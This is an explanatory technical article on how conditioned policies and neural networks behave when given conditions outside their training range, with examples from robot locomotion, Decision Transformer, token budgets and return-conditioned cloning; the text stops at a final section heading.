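# How conditioned policies behave outside the range of conditions they were trained on

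## Conditioned policies and the range of their conditions

In machine learning, a policy is a rule for turning a situation into an action. A conditioned policy takes one more input, a condition, which selects among the behaviours that one trained model can produce. It is usually written π(a | s, c), the probability of action a given the situation, or state, s and the condition c. A condition may be a speed, a target score, a place to reach, a length limit or a set of weights on competing aims. The user sets it at run time, so engineers do not need to train a separate model for each setting.

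The user can also set the condition to a value that training never covered. A model trained on settings from 0 to 10 will usually accept 25 and return an output with no error message. The quality of that output depends on where the new value lies relative to the trained ones and on whether any output could satisfy the request.

### Three examples

In *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning*, Margolis, Yang and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) to train a controller for the Mini Cheetah, a 9 kg four-legged robot from MIT. In each simulated episode, the software drew a command (a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turn rate), and the reward rose as the robot's motion came closer to it. On the real robot, a person sets the same three numbers with a remote control.

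The range of commands started at ±1 m/s and ±1 rad/s (a radian is about 57 degrees) and grew during training wherever the robot succeeded, because learning failed when the software drew from the full range of ±4 m/s and ±5 rad/s from the start. *Learning Terrain-Specialized Policies for Adaptive Locomotion in Challenging Environments* (2025) describes a similar widening grid of commands. With such methods, the trained range can end at values that no designer specified.

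A game-playing policy can take a target score as its condition instead. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trained a network on recordings of another program learning to play Atari games. An episode's return is the sum of its rewards, and the return-to-go at any step is the sum still to come. The other program had played without a target, so the researchers added one afterwards by labelling each recorded step with its return-to-go. The network learned to predict the recorded action from this label and the recent past. At test time, the user enters the desired score, and the software subtracts points from it as the player earns them.

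The third example is a language model with a budget of tokens (words or pieces of words). In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) appended "Think for n tokens" to each mathematics problem, drawing n uniformly between 100 and 4,000. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.0003 for every token by which the output missed n, so a miss of 1,000 tokens lowered the reward by 0.3. After training, the user picks n. *BudgetThinker* (2025) instead conveys the budget through special tokens that the software inserts while the model is writing.

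Each Atari label is a score that some behaviour actually earned from that point in the game. Robot commands and token budgets are drawn by software before the behaviour happens, so some of them may well be impossible to satisfy.

### Learning from recordings

The Atari player learned from offline data, meaning a fixed set of recordings, and could not try anything new. The simplest way to use such data is behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the recorded action in each state. *Learning to Play by Imitating Humans* (2020) likens the result to the average of the demonstrated actions, which is a poor target when the recordings mix good and bad play.

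Conditioning lets a policy learn from recordings of mixed quality while keeping good behavior separate from bad. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, pointed out that a weak performance is still an ideal demonstration of how to get a weak score. A policy can therefore be trained on every recording, each labeled with its result, and then be asked for a good result. When Chen and colleagues removed the return label from their network, which leaves plain cloning, its score in Breakout fell from 268 to 139, on a scale where a professional gamer gets 100. In Qbert the label made no clear difference (15 with it, 17 without). The label can also be a goal, which is a state that the same recording reached later. *RvS* (2021) names goal-conditioned and reward-conditioned cloning as the most common forms.

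Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a network learns given unlimited data. Write β(a | s) for the mix of behaviour that produced the recordings. Then

π(a | s, c) = β(a | s) × P(c | s, a) / P(c | s).

The policy weights how often each action was taken in the recorded data by how often the requested return followed it. Suppose that in some state the recorded players went left half the time and right half the time, and that 10% of the left turns and 40% of the right turns led to a return of 100. When 100 is requested, the policy goes right with probability 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.25, or 80%, where 0.25 is the share of all turns that led to 100.

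If no recording has return c from state s, the denominator P(c | s) is zero and the formula is undefined. The network still outputs an action, which depends on its architecture and what it learned at other settings.

### How a condition enters the network

The simplest method is to append the condition to the state. The Mini Cheetah's controller receives 42 numbers per time step, of which 39 come from its sensors and its previous action and three are the command. Chen and colleagues instead gave the target return its own token, so that each time step of a game becomes three tokens (return-to-go, state, action). A learned linear layer turns the return, a single number, into the vector for that token, and a normalisation step then rescales the vector to a standard size. A budget can also be written into a prompt as text, in which case "Think for 9000 tokens" is made of familiar digits even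 if no training prompt asked for 9,000.

Image generators and some robot policies produce their outputs by diffusion or flow. A diffusion model trains on examples with random noise added, and generates by starting from pure noise and removing it gradually. This requires the score function, which *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) writes as S(x) = ∇ log P(x). It gives the direction in which a small change to x raises its probability fastest. For a bell curve with mean m and variance σ², the score is (m − x)/σ², which points back toward the mean and grows with distance from it. A conditional model learns a separate score function for each condition c. A flow model instead learns a velocity field, which carries a random starting point to a finished output. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) trains its velocity field by penalising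 the squared difference between the network's velocity and that of a known path from noise to a recorded action. Both kinds of model can represent several distinct answers to one request, whereas a network that predicts the average action would steer into an obstacle that half the demonstrators passed on the left and half on the right.

Diffusion models often get their condition with gaps. During training, the software replaces c at random with a null token, a placeholder that means "no condition". As *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) explains, a single network then serves as both a conditional and an unconditional model. The user can combine the two predictions:

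S(x, null) + w × [S(x, c) − S(x, null)].

The factor w is the guidance weight. *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) explains that w = 0 ignores the condition, w = 1 gives the ordinary conditional model, and anything above 1 exaggerates the difference that the condition makes. Training does not involve w. The network learns the conditional and unconditional predictions, and the formula mixes them afterwards, so the mixture matches something the network learned to produce only when w is 0 or 1.

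### In between, out of range, or in a corner

A hypothetical robot is trained on commands to run straight ahead at 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 m/s and commands to spin on the spot at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 rad/s. On a chart with speed along the bottom and turn rate up the side, these commands form an L. A new command can lie off the L in several ways.

| Command | Where it lies | Sideways acceleration it needs | Feasible on a floor that allows 7.8 m/s²? |
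|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m/s, no turn | In between | 0 | Yes |
| 6 m/s, no turn | Out of range | 0 | Depends on the motors |
| 1 m/s, turning at 1 rad/s | Corner | 1 m/s² | Yes |
| 3 m/s, turning at 4 rad/s | Corner | 12 m/s² | No |

An in-between condition is an untrained value that lies between trained ones. An out-of-range condition is below the smallest or above the largest trained value on at least one dimension. A corner combines values that training covered separately but rarely or never together. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls corners "combinatorial interpolation", and *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) calls them "out-of-combination".

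A new combination of conditions can look safer than it is, because each value appeared separately in training. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a simulated world in which friction varies while gravity stays fixed, and gravity varies while friction stays fixed. Such data contain no evidence about what happens when both change. Varying the two factors together at least a little during training makes every kind of generalisation easier.

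### Was the condition seen, and is it feasible?

The last column of the table covers whether a condition is feasible, meaning that some behaviour could satisfy it in the given situation. People often confuse this with what the second column covers. A robot moving at speed v and turning at rate ω needs a sideways acceleration of v × ω, which friction has to supply. On a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.8, friction can supply at most about 7.8 m/s², so no controller, however well trained, can run at 3 m/s while turning at 4 rad/s. Margolis and colleagues found a limit of this form in their own robot, whose achievable turn rate fell roughly in inverse proportion to its speed.

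So a failure at 1 m/s and 1 rad/s would be evidence that the network generalises badly, but a failure at 3 m/s and 4 rad/s is not. The same distinction applies to target scores. Better play may still reach a target above any score in the recordings, but no player can reach a target above the highest score the game allows.

A condition can also be familiar from training and still be infeasible. In one version of their training, Margolis and colleagues drew speed and turn rate independently, which often produced physically impossible commands. More practice at those commands could not have helped, and it interfered with learning the rest. Their better version tracked speed and turn rate jointly and added new commands only next to ones at which the robot had succeeded.

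Whether a condition falls within the training range also depends on the state, because the policy takes both as inputs and training has to cover them jointly. A target of 50 points may be ordinary at the start of a game but new with ten seconds left, if no player in the training data ever scored more than 5 in ten seconds. A policy that subtracts the points it has scored from its target can end up in this position by starting badly, since it then carries nearly the whole target into the final seconds.

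Brandfonbrener and colleagues require the requested return to have had probability at least α in the recordings, in every state. Under this condition, they guarantee that the return lost through imperfect training is at most (C/α) × H² × √(2L), where H is the length of the episode, L is the training error, and C is an upper limit on how much more often the policy visits any state than the recordings did. Halving α doubles the guaranteed limit on the loss, and there is no guarantee when α is zero.

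### Stitching

When the condition is a goal, joint coverage fails if a start and a goal each appear in the training data but never together. Suppose the recordings include trips from home to the station and from the station to the airport, but none from home to the airport. Joining the two recorded trips to get from home to the airport is called stitching.

Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* with an example that has five states and two data-collecting policies. Together, the recordings contain the steps from state 2 to state 3 and from state 3 to state 4, but neither policy ever goes from 2 to 4. The training pair "in state 2, aiming for state 4" therefore never occurs, however many recordings the two policies produce. In experiments on data that deliberately omitted such pairs, goal- and return-conditioned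 cloning failed to stitch parts of different recordings together. Relabelling some recordings with goals from other recordings that passed nearby improved performance by a factor of up to 2.5.

Traditional reinforcement learning can stitch by using temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of a state from the estimated value of the next one. The estimate for the airport therefore affects the estimate for the station, and then the one for home. Monte Carlo learning instead uses only the returns of complete recorded episodes, and researchers long assumed that it could not stitch.

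That assumption now looks too strong. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) had agents carry boxes around a grid. In one task, training always began with some boxes already in place and the test began with none. Monte Carlo agents often coped about as well as temporal-difference agents, and enlarging the network made more difference than the choice of method. In a harder task, agents trained on moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid and were tested on a diagonal move. Performance dropped quickly as the number of boxes grew, and even temporal-difference agents could fail, partly because half-finished moves produced arrangements that had never appeared in training. All these agents learned by trial and error and estimated the value of each action, so the results don't show that networks that clone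 a fixed set of recordings, the kind Ghugare and colleagues tested, can stitch too.

### What counts as outside depends on the coordinates

The same command can be a corner or an in-between value, depending on which variables describe it. The earlier command of 1 m/s at 1 rad/s is a corner on axes of speed and turn rate. But it also describes a circle with a radius of 1 m. The imaginary robot trained on straight lines (infinite radius) and on spinning in place (zero radius), so on a radius axis the command is an in-between value.

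Designers change these descriptions for practical reasons. A sprinting humanoid twists its torso with every stride, which makes the measured turn rate unreliable. Above 2 m/s, *Push the Limit* (2026) therefore rewards the robot for travelling along a commanded heading, and uses the turn-rate reward only at lower speeds.

Netanyahu and colleagues handle out-of-range conditions by changing the coordinates that describe them. If training covers goals from 0 to 10 cm along a table and the user asks for 14 cm, their method can rewrite that goal as a position of 8 cm plus a difference of 6 cm. The training set contains the 8 cm position and many pairs of goals 6 cm apart, so both values are in range and only their combination is new. Jung and colleagues apply the same rewriting to robots that work from camera images.

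The corner still has to be solvable, and in general it may be as hard as the original problem. Netanyahu and colleagues get a guarantee by assuming that the position and the difference interact in a simple, multiplication-like way. In a two-by-two multiplication table with 2 and 4 in the top row and 3 at the start of the bottom row, the missing entry must be 6. The three known cells determine the fourth only because the table follows a rule of that kind.

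Weights on competing aims are a special case because their trained range can include every valid setting. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) write a user's preferences into a language model's prompt as a list of weights that are never negative and always sum to one. The most extreme valid lists are the one-hot weights, such as (1, 0, 0), which put all the weight on a single aim. Every other valid list is a weighted average of these. For example, (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) is 0.2 of (1, 0, 0), 0.3 of (0, 1, 0) and 0.5 of (0, 0, 1). The set of all weighted averages of the trained points is their convex hull. Once training includes all the one-hot weights, no valid setting lies outside that hull, so any failure to generalize must occur between trained settings.

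The proviso about the one-hot weights matters. For a comparison in a toy task, He and colleagues ran a simpler method at weights from 0.1 to 0.9, leaving out 0 and 1. For a single model trained on only those settings, 0.95 would be out of range. A setting inside the hull can also be far from every training example. With three aims and only the one-hot weights trained, an equal mix of all three is in the middle of the hull, as far as possible from its nearest trained setting.

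If the weights express only how important each reward is, any valid weights pose a sensible problem, which is to maximise the weighted sum of the rewards. But He and colleagues also push the model's average rewards to match the weights numerically, and for some valid weights there may be no way of writing that achieves this.

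## What a network does with an input outside its training range

Suppose a robot takes two steps per second and a network chooses the length of each step. To move at c metres per second, the robot needs steps of c/2 metres. Engineers train the network on speed commands from −1 to 1 m/s, where a negative command means walking backwards, and the network learns the relation almost perfectly. Then someone enters 2 m/s. The right answer is a step of 1 m, but no training example covers that command.

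### Why the training loss leaves the answer open

The training loss measures a network's error on its training examples. Suppose the robot's network computes

step = c/2 + k × max(0, c − 1).

The second term is zero for every command up to 1, so k does not affect the training loss. At a command of 2, the step is 1 + k metres, which is 1 m (the right length) if k = 0, no movement if k = −1, and 4 m if k = 3. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each number in a network according to its effect on the training loss, so k keeps its random starting value unless the engineers add a penalty on large weights, which shrinks it towards zero.

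Real networks have the same freedom on a larger scale. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (Ousherovitch and Wang, 2026) points out that infinitely many functions match any training set and disagree arbitrarily outside it. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that weights can reach the lowest possible training loss and still give arbitrarily large outputs outside the training range, even in an architecture that normally keeps outputs bounded. Any guarantee must therefore account for how training selects among equally good fits.

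The encoding of the input also affects how a network extrapolates. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares two models that differ only in how the input is transformed before it enters. Their training losses are indistinguishable, but they extrapolate differently. A compass heading shows why. 370 is a new number to a network that receives headings in degrees, but 370° and 10° are the same input if the network receives the sine and cosine of the heading.

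In theory and in experiments, four responses to an out-of-range input keep turning up. For the walking robot they look like this:

| Response | Step at 1 m/s | Step at 2 m/s | Step at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues in a straight line | 0.50 m | 1.00 m | 5.00 m |
| Flattens | 0.50 m | 0.82 m | 1.08 m |
| Reverts to the best constant | 0.50 m | Somewhere between 0.50 m and 0 | 0 |
| Ignores the command | 0.30 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |

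The flattening network computes 1.08 × tanh(c/2), where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. Its output stays within 2 cm of the right step throughout the trained range. The best constant output is zero because forward and backward steps average out. The last row shows a robot that was already walking with 0.30 m steps and keeps taking them. The straight line gives the right step at every speed in the table, although a small robot could not take a 5 m step.

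### Continuing in a straight line

Each unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through an activation function. The best-known activation function is ReLU, which outputs max(0, x), so its graph is flat up to a kink at zero and rises in a straight line after it. Along any straight line through the input space, the output of a ReLU network has a finite number of kinks, and beyond the last one it changes at a constant rate.

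That argument does not say how far out the last kink lies. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that the output becomes nearly straight quite soon. Let v be a direction from the origin (the point where all inputs are zero), and let t be the distance already travelled along it. Then for any further distance h,

f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β × h as t → ∞,

where β is a constant slope that depends on the direction and the training data. The measured slope comes within ε of β once t is of the order of 1/ε.

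The proof assumes a two-layer ReLU network trained with squared error in the "neural tangent kernel regime", an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. Training is then equivalent to a simpler method called kernel regression. Ordinary networks also behaved as the proof predicts in experiments with different depths, widths and learning rates. Straight lines fitted to their predictions outside the training range always had an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

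The theorem describes rays from the origin, along which all the inputs grow together. Raising only the speed command, with the robot's sensor readings fixed, moves the input along a different line. The output still becomes straight eventually, because it has a last kink along that line too, but the theorem gives no rate for this case. The final slope is the same for all sensor readings, but the readings can shift the output up or down and change where the last kink falls. The same command of 2 m/s might therefore produce a sensible step in one posture and a far too long one in another.

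A straight continuation is right if the true relation is linear and the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. Xu and colleagues proved that, under these conditions and the same idealisation, the network converges to the true function everywhere as the number of examples grows. If speed is the network's only input, commands from −1 to 1 cover both directions, but commands from 0 to 1 cover only one. In their experiments, errors were much larger when some inputs always had the same sign or when one input never varied.

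Beyond its training range, a ReLU network continues in a roughly straight line, so its predictions drift from the true relation if that relation curves. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of x², with training inputs from −3 to 3. The curve has a slope of about 6 near x = 3, so the network continues roughly as 6x − 9 and gives 27 instead of 36 at x = 6. Braking distance also grows with the square of speed, so a robot that estimated it with such a network would begin to brake too late at speeds above the training range.

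A ReLU network can extrapolate some functions with kinks accurately. For example, |x| has its only kink at zero, and a network trained on both sides of zero extrapolates with essentially no error. But a network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth will not reproduce the other forty-seven, even though it could represent all of them.

### From one unit to a whole network

For tanh and ReLU networks, the graph of the activation function shows roughly how the output behaves far outside the training range. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved that a tanh network of any depth approaches a constant far out in any direction, while a ReLU network approaches a straight line. A saturating activation such as tanh limits the output, but the limit is harder to predict and can be well above anything in the training data.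 When Rocha and colleagues fitted x² with a network of sigmoid units, which are S-shaped like tanh, its output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although no training value exceeded 9.

Rocha and colleagues trained a 64-unit network on x² using GELU, an activation common in transformers (the architecture behind most language models). Outside the training range, the network's output grew in both directions. The shape of a single GELU unit, which is nearly zero for large negative inputs and nearly straight for large positive ones, wrongly suggests that the output would flatten on one side. It grew on both sides because 34 units had positive input weights and keep growing to the right, while the other 30 had negative weights and keep growing to the left. At x = 200 and x = −200 the network returned about 1,100 and 1,180, where the true value is 40,000. Of 15 networks of various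 widths, 14 grew in both directions. In the exception, every input weight had ended up positive, and the output flattened on the left.

Many current language models use gated units, which apply an activation to one weighted sum and multiply the result by another. *Divine Benevolence is an x^2* (Queiruga, 2026) shows that the product contains an x² term whenever the gate is open, so such a unit continues as a parabola. Queiruga measured how this improves the fit inside the training range but did not test extrapolation. In earlier experiments by Xu and colleagues, two-layer networks with a squaring activation extrapolated quadratic functions well, but four-layer networks did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

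Good training results do not depend on that growth. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) replaced the gate in SwiGLU, a popular gated design, with one that rises to a peak and then falls back to zero. Models with the two gates had closely matched training curves. But suppressing the growing part of the gate in a trained SwiGLU model made the model worse. Each model had adapted to its own gate, so models with similar training curves can behave very differently at large inputs.

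An activation chosen to suit the task may still fail to extrapolate. Ziyin and colleagues proposed x + sin²(x) for repeating patterns and reported that it could continue a sine wave. In *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022) found that networks with this activation consistently failed to continue such patterns and often fitted the training points with a needlessly high frequency.

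### Normalisation puts a ceiling on the output

Most modern networks also contain layers that rescale their signals. One of these, Layer Norm, subtracts the average from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Ziomek and colleagues proved that a single Layer Norm anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully connected network keeps its expected output within a finite bound for every input. Without Layer Norm, the output grows without limit for some training sets. In their small-scale tests, ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with Layer Norm quickly levelled off.

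Levelling off can improve accuracy. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested them on larger ones. Networks with Layer Norm had an R² of 0.50 on the larger proteins, compared with 0.31 for networks without it, although both kinds were almost equally accurate on small proteins. A ceiling makes the answer wrong if the true trend continues, as it does for the walking robot, and the researchers do not claim that a bounded answer is always right.

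A ceiling can also make different requests nearly indistinguishable. In Chen and colleagues' Atari player, the token for a target return R starts as R × w + b, where w and b are learned vectors. When R is large, b hardly matters, so doubling R barely changes the result after normalisation.

In a transformer, whether normalisation bounds the prediction depends on where it is placed. Residual connections carry signals around the normalised parts of each block, so large values can still pass through. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, proved that normalisation just before the final readout bounds the prediction, but normalisation inside the blocks alone does not. Ziomek and colleagues' theorem, which allows the normalisation layer to be anywhere, covers fully connected networks without residual connections, so the two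 results are consistent.

Naim and colleagues also tested how transformers extrapolate. They gave a 12-layer model pairs of inputs and outputs from an unknown function and asked for the output at a new input. The pairs act as a condition because they determine which function the model should compute. In training, the functions' coefficients lay between −1 and 1. For straight-line functions, the mean squared error was 0.000009 in that range, 0.04 when coefficients went up to 2 in absolute value, and 27 when they went up to 10. Least squares, a textbook method, made no error on the same examples.

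The transformer's predictions levelled off at fixed values. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024) found that these limits correspond to the smallest and largest values in training, and that they were slightly wider in a larger model (about ±13.7, compared with ±12 in a smaller one).

Naim and colleagues removed the ceiling by retraining the model without the final normalisation, but the error at coefficients up to 10 was still 36. They found another weakness in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on different parts of its input. When the new input came from a range nine times wider than in training, the first layer effectively used only about two positions in the prompt. Spreading the attention more evenly did not correct the predictions. These were small models trained on artificial functions, so the numbers may not carry over to large language models.

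Simpler networks can also level off at the edge of their training range. Ousherovitch and Wang simulated a cannon and trained a network on launch speeds from 30 to 60. At 65, the network predicted too short a shot. Without air resistance, distance grows with the square of launch speed, so the shot should go about 17% further than at 60. Continuing in a straight line from the edge would have come within 1% of the correct distance, so the network fell short of even a linear extrapolation. In related tests, networks given the true values of the out-of-range parameters did little better than networks that had to infer them, so the difficulty was evidently in using the new values.

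### Falling back on the best constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found another pattern in networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images and text. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions moved towards the optimal constant solution. This is the one answer that would give the lowest training loss if the network could not see its input:

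f* = the f that minimises (1/N) × Σ L(f, yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the right answer to the i-th of N training examples and L is the loss. With squared error, f* is the average of the right answers. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it is the frequency of each class, so a classifier trained on ten equally common classes would give each of them 10%.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, with changes such as added noise or sketches in place of photographs. To measure how unfamiliar the new inputs were, they trained a small separate model to distinguish them from the training data. The more easily this model could tell the two apart, the closer the main network's predictions were to the constant. The pattern held for three loss functions and for both transformers and convolutional networks (a standard design for images). It did not always hold for adversarial inputs, which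 are altered on purpose to mislead a network.

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. After training, the matrices respond mainly to the few directions in which the training data vary. Much of an unfamiliar input lies outside those directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. Kang and colleagues calculated what the biases alone would produce and found that it was close to the optimal constant.

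Whether the constant is cautious depends on what the network predicts. In one test, a program earned 1 point for naming the right class out of ten, lost 4 for naming a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining. Naming any particular class scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average. A network trained to predict these rewards therefore abstains by default, and it did so more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier's constant is a set of class frequencies, so it kept naming classes however strange the image was.

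For the walking robot, the constant is a step of zero. That is cautious if the robot is standing, but it might make a running robot fall. The constant also depends on the mix of commands in training. With commands spread evenly from 0 to 1 m/s, it would be the average step of 0.25 m, and a robot told to go at 2 m/s would walk at 0.5 m/s. Kang and colleagues left imitation learning and other multi-step control problems to future work, so their experiments do not establish that policies revert in this way.

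### How a straight line and a constant can both be right

Unlimited growth and reversion to a constant look incompatible, but one network can do both. For their theory, Kang and colleagues considered ReLU networks with a single bias, b, at the end. In such a network, doubling the input doubles everything except the bias. For an input of size z in direction u,

output = b + z × g(u).

This is exactly a straight line in z, as Xu and colleagues would predict. Reversion to a constant means that g(u) is close to zero when the direction u is unfamiliar, but this keeps the output close to b only while the input is small. If g(u) is 0.01, an input of size 1 gives b + 0.01, but an input of size 1,000 gives b + 10. Kang and colleagues' theory covers only inputs of size 1 or less, and their image tests changed what the pictures looked like without making the pixel values ever larger.

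The two results therefore apply to different kinds of condition. Raising a speed command from 1 to 2 m/s moves the input further in a direction that training covered, so without normalisation the output will probably continue in a straight line. A goal photograph of an unfamiliar kind of room is no larger an input than the training photographs but points in a new direction, so reversion to a constant output is more likely. Rocha and colleagues likewise limit their warning about runaway outputs to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation. They add that the constant output may be the more dangerous failure, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible, middling answer than an absurd one.

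### A condition the network never learned to use

A network may also give the same output at every setting because it ignores the condition. This can happen when the condition adds no information about the action beyond what the state provides. If the condition is equally likely after every action, the ratio P(c | s, a) / P(c | s) in the formula of Brandfonbrener and colleagues is 1, and c drops out. This may have been true of the return label in Qbert, where removing it made no clear difference to the Atari player's score.

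The walking robot could end up the same way if every recording held one speed for a long time. Its current stride would then indicate the command, and a network could predict the next step by repeating the last one. It would still respond to a push or a slope, unlike a network that has fully reverted to a constant. Engineers can detect the fault within the trained range by holding the sensor readings fixed and moving the command from −1 to 1 m/s. A network that ignores the command will output the same step throughout, while the other three networks in the table will change theirs. Those three will behave almost identically until the command passes 1 m/s.

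## Asking for a higher score than the data contain

People who train a policy on recordings usually want it to do better than the recordings. A policy conditioned on returns seems to make this easy to request, since the user can set a target above the best recorded score. The result depends mostly on the recordings and on how the target is fed into the network.

### How a target steers an episode

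In a recorded game of four steps with rewards of 0, 3, 0 and 2, the return-to-go labels are 5, 5, 2 and 2. In Atari games, Decision Transformer, from Chen and colleagues, receives such labels, along with the states and actions, for the last 30 time steps (50 in Pong). Its training loss, which is cross-entropy for button presses and mean squared error for continuous movements, measures only how well the network predicts actions. It doesn't compare the score that the policy achieves with the score that the user requested.

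At run time, a target of 9 becomes 6 after a reward of 3. If the policy hits its target exactly, the return-to-go is zero when the episode ends.

RvS, a simpler design from the 2021 paper of that name, uses a plain feedforward network. It receives the current state and the average reward that the policy still needs per step:

ω = return-to-go / steps remaining.

For an episode of 1,000 steps and a target of 5,000, ω starts at 5. If the robot has earned only 3,000 after 900 steps, ω has risen to 2,000 / 100 = 20, which may be far outside the trained range.

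### Above the best recording

When Chen and colleagues varied the target score over a wide range, the achieved score was highly correlated with it on every task and matched it almost perfectly in Pong and for two simulated running robots. In some Atari games, including Seaquest, they could also prompt the policy with a target higher than any score in the data, and they concluded that the policy can sometimes extrapolate.

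Seaquest is weak evidence for that conclusion. The policy's average score there was 2.5, on a scale where random play gets 0 and a professional gamer gets 100. The recordings were poor, which left a lot of room for a slightly better player to beat them, and good recordings would be harder to beat.

*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) looks at high targets more closely. It uses D4RL, a benchmark of recordings from simulated robots, scored so that an expert gets 100. The "medium" data come from a policy about a third as good as an expert. The "medium-replay" data were recorded while that policy was still learning, and the "medium-expert" data combine medium and expert recordings.

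For a two-legged walking robot, the achieved return followed the target up to about the best return in the data. Beyond that point, RvS trained on medium-replay data got much worse, while Decision Transformer held steady. RvS also held steady on the other two datasets. RvS is fragile when good recordings are scarce, as in medium-replay, where most recordings have low returns and the network sees few examples that connect a high target with good actions.

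### Stable because it ignores the target

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that Decision Transformer handles extreme targets by ignoring them. The target has its own token, so the attention layers can skip it and still predict the action from the state tokens. RvS mixes the target with the state from the first layer, so it cannot separate them as easily.

To test this, they built DT-Concat, a version of Decision Transformer that joins the return and the state into one token. Its performance depended strongly on the target return and dropped quickly once the target was outside the training range. Results averaged over ten training runs fit their explanation.

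Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, found the same inattention at ordinary targets. They trained Decision Transformer on medium-replay data from a simulated four-legged robot, and its first attention layer put most of its weight on state tokens and very little on return tokens. For every target they tried, the return-to-go fell in a nearly straight line during the episode and ended far below zero, because the robot kept collecting rewards after it had reached the requested total.

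DT-Concat may have failed for another reason. If it rescales its joint token to a standard size, as Decision Transformer does with separate tokens, a very large target would take up most of the token and leave little information about the state. The robot might then fall over because the network has too little information about the robot's posture. The experiment does not distinguish this explanation from the one Nguyen and colleagues give.

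On either account, a curve that stays flat for targets above the best recorded return shows only that a high target doesn't lower the score, not that the policy has learned anything about how to score higher.

### Two repairs

Nguyen and colleagues proposed two changes to training. The first, trajectory weighting, shows the network good recordings more often. It sorts the recordings into 20 bins by return and draws from bin b with a probability proportional to

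f / (f + λ) × exp(−(r* − r) / κ),

where f is the bin's share of the recordings, r is its average return and r* is the best return in the data. They set κ to the gap between the best return and the 90th percentile. A bin at the 90th percentile therefore gets exp(−1), or about 37%, of the exponential factor that a bin at the very top would get. The first factor stops a handful of recordings from dominating. With λ = 0.01, it is 0.95 for a bin that holds 20% of the data but only 0.09 for one that holds 0.1%.

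The second change, conservative regularisation, gives the network training examples with high targets. The ordinary training loss doesn't constrain the network's response to such targets. The method takes the best 5% of recordings and adds a random amount to their return labels, enough to raise the starting label to at least the highest return in the data. The network must still predict the recorded action, so it is trained to respond to high targets with the actions in the best recordings.

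The table gives scores for RvS when the target is always an expert's return.

| Training | Half-cheetah, medium | Walker, medium-replay | Average of nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RvS | 16.2 | 54.0 | 64.6 |
| Weighting only | 4.0 | 61.2 | 61.7 |
| Conservative regularisation only | 40.7 | 62.0 | 73.1 |
| Both | 42.2 | 72.8 | 76.5 |

Weighting alone lowered the average, because the score still collapsed at high targets. The full method also raised Decision Transformer's average from 66.7 to 71.9. Extending the regularisation from the best 5% of recordings to all of them led to poor performance on medium-replay data, because the network then learned to produce the actions of bad recordings when given a very high target.

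Nearly two-thirds of the gain for RvS came from two of the three datasets for the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner. Plain RvS scored 16.2 and −0.4 on those two, largely because an expert's return was a bad target for it. The original RvS work had tuned the target for each task. In tests on the three walker datasets, the best target for plain RvS was 0.8 times the highest recorded return on one dataset and equal to it on the other two. Capping the target near the highest recorded return is therefore a reasonable quick fix, but the best cap varies, and finding it requires trial runs that offline learning is meant to avoid.

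A user who only wants a high score may not need a target. Plain cloning of the best 10% of recordings averaged 74.0, close to the 76.5 of RvS with both repairs. CQL, a temporal-difference learning method, averaged 80.6.

In Atari, Nguyen and colleagues set the target in Qbert and Seaquest to five times the best recorded return. Plain RvS scored −0.4 and 0.2 on the gamer scale, and the repaired version scored 19.1 and 1.4. Although these scores are low, the repaired policy's returns were well above the best in the recordings. This is possible because a player who consistently makes good moves can beat recordings in which every player made them only some of the time, even without knowing any move that the recordings lack.

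### When a high score was luck

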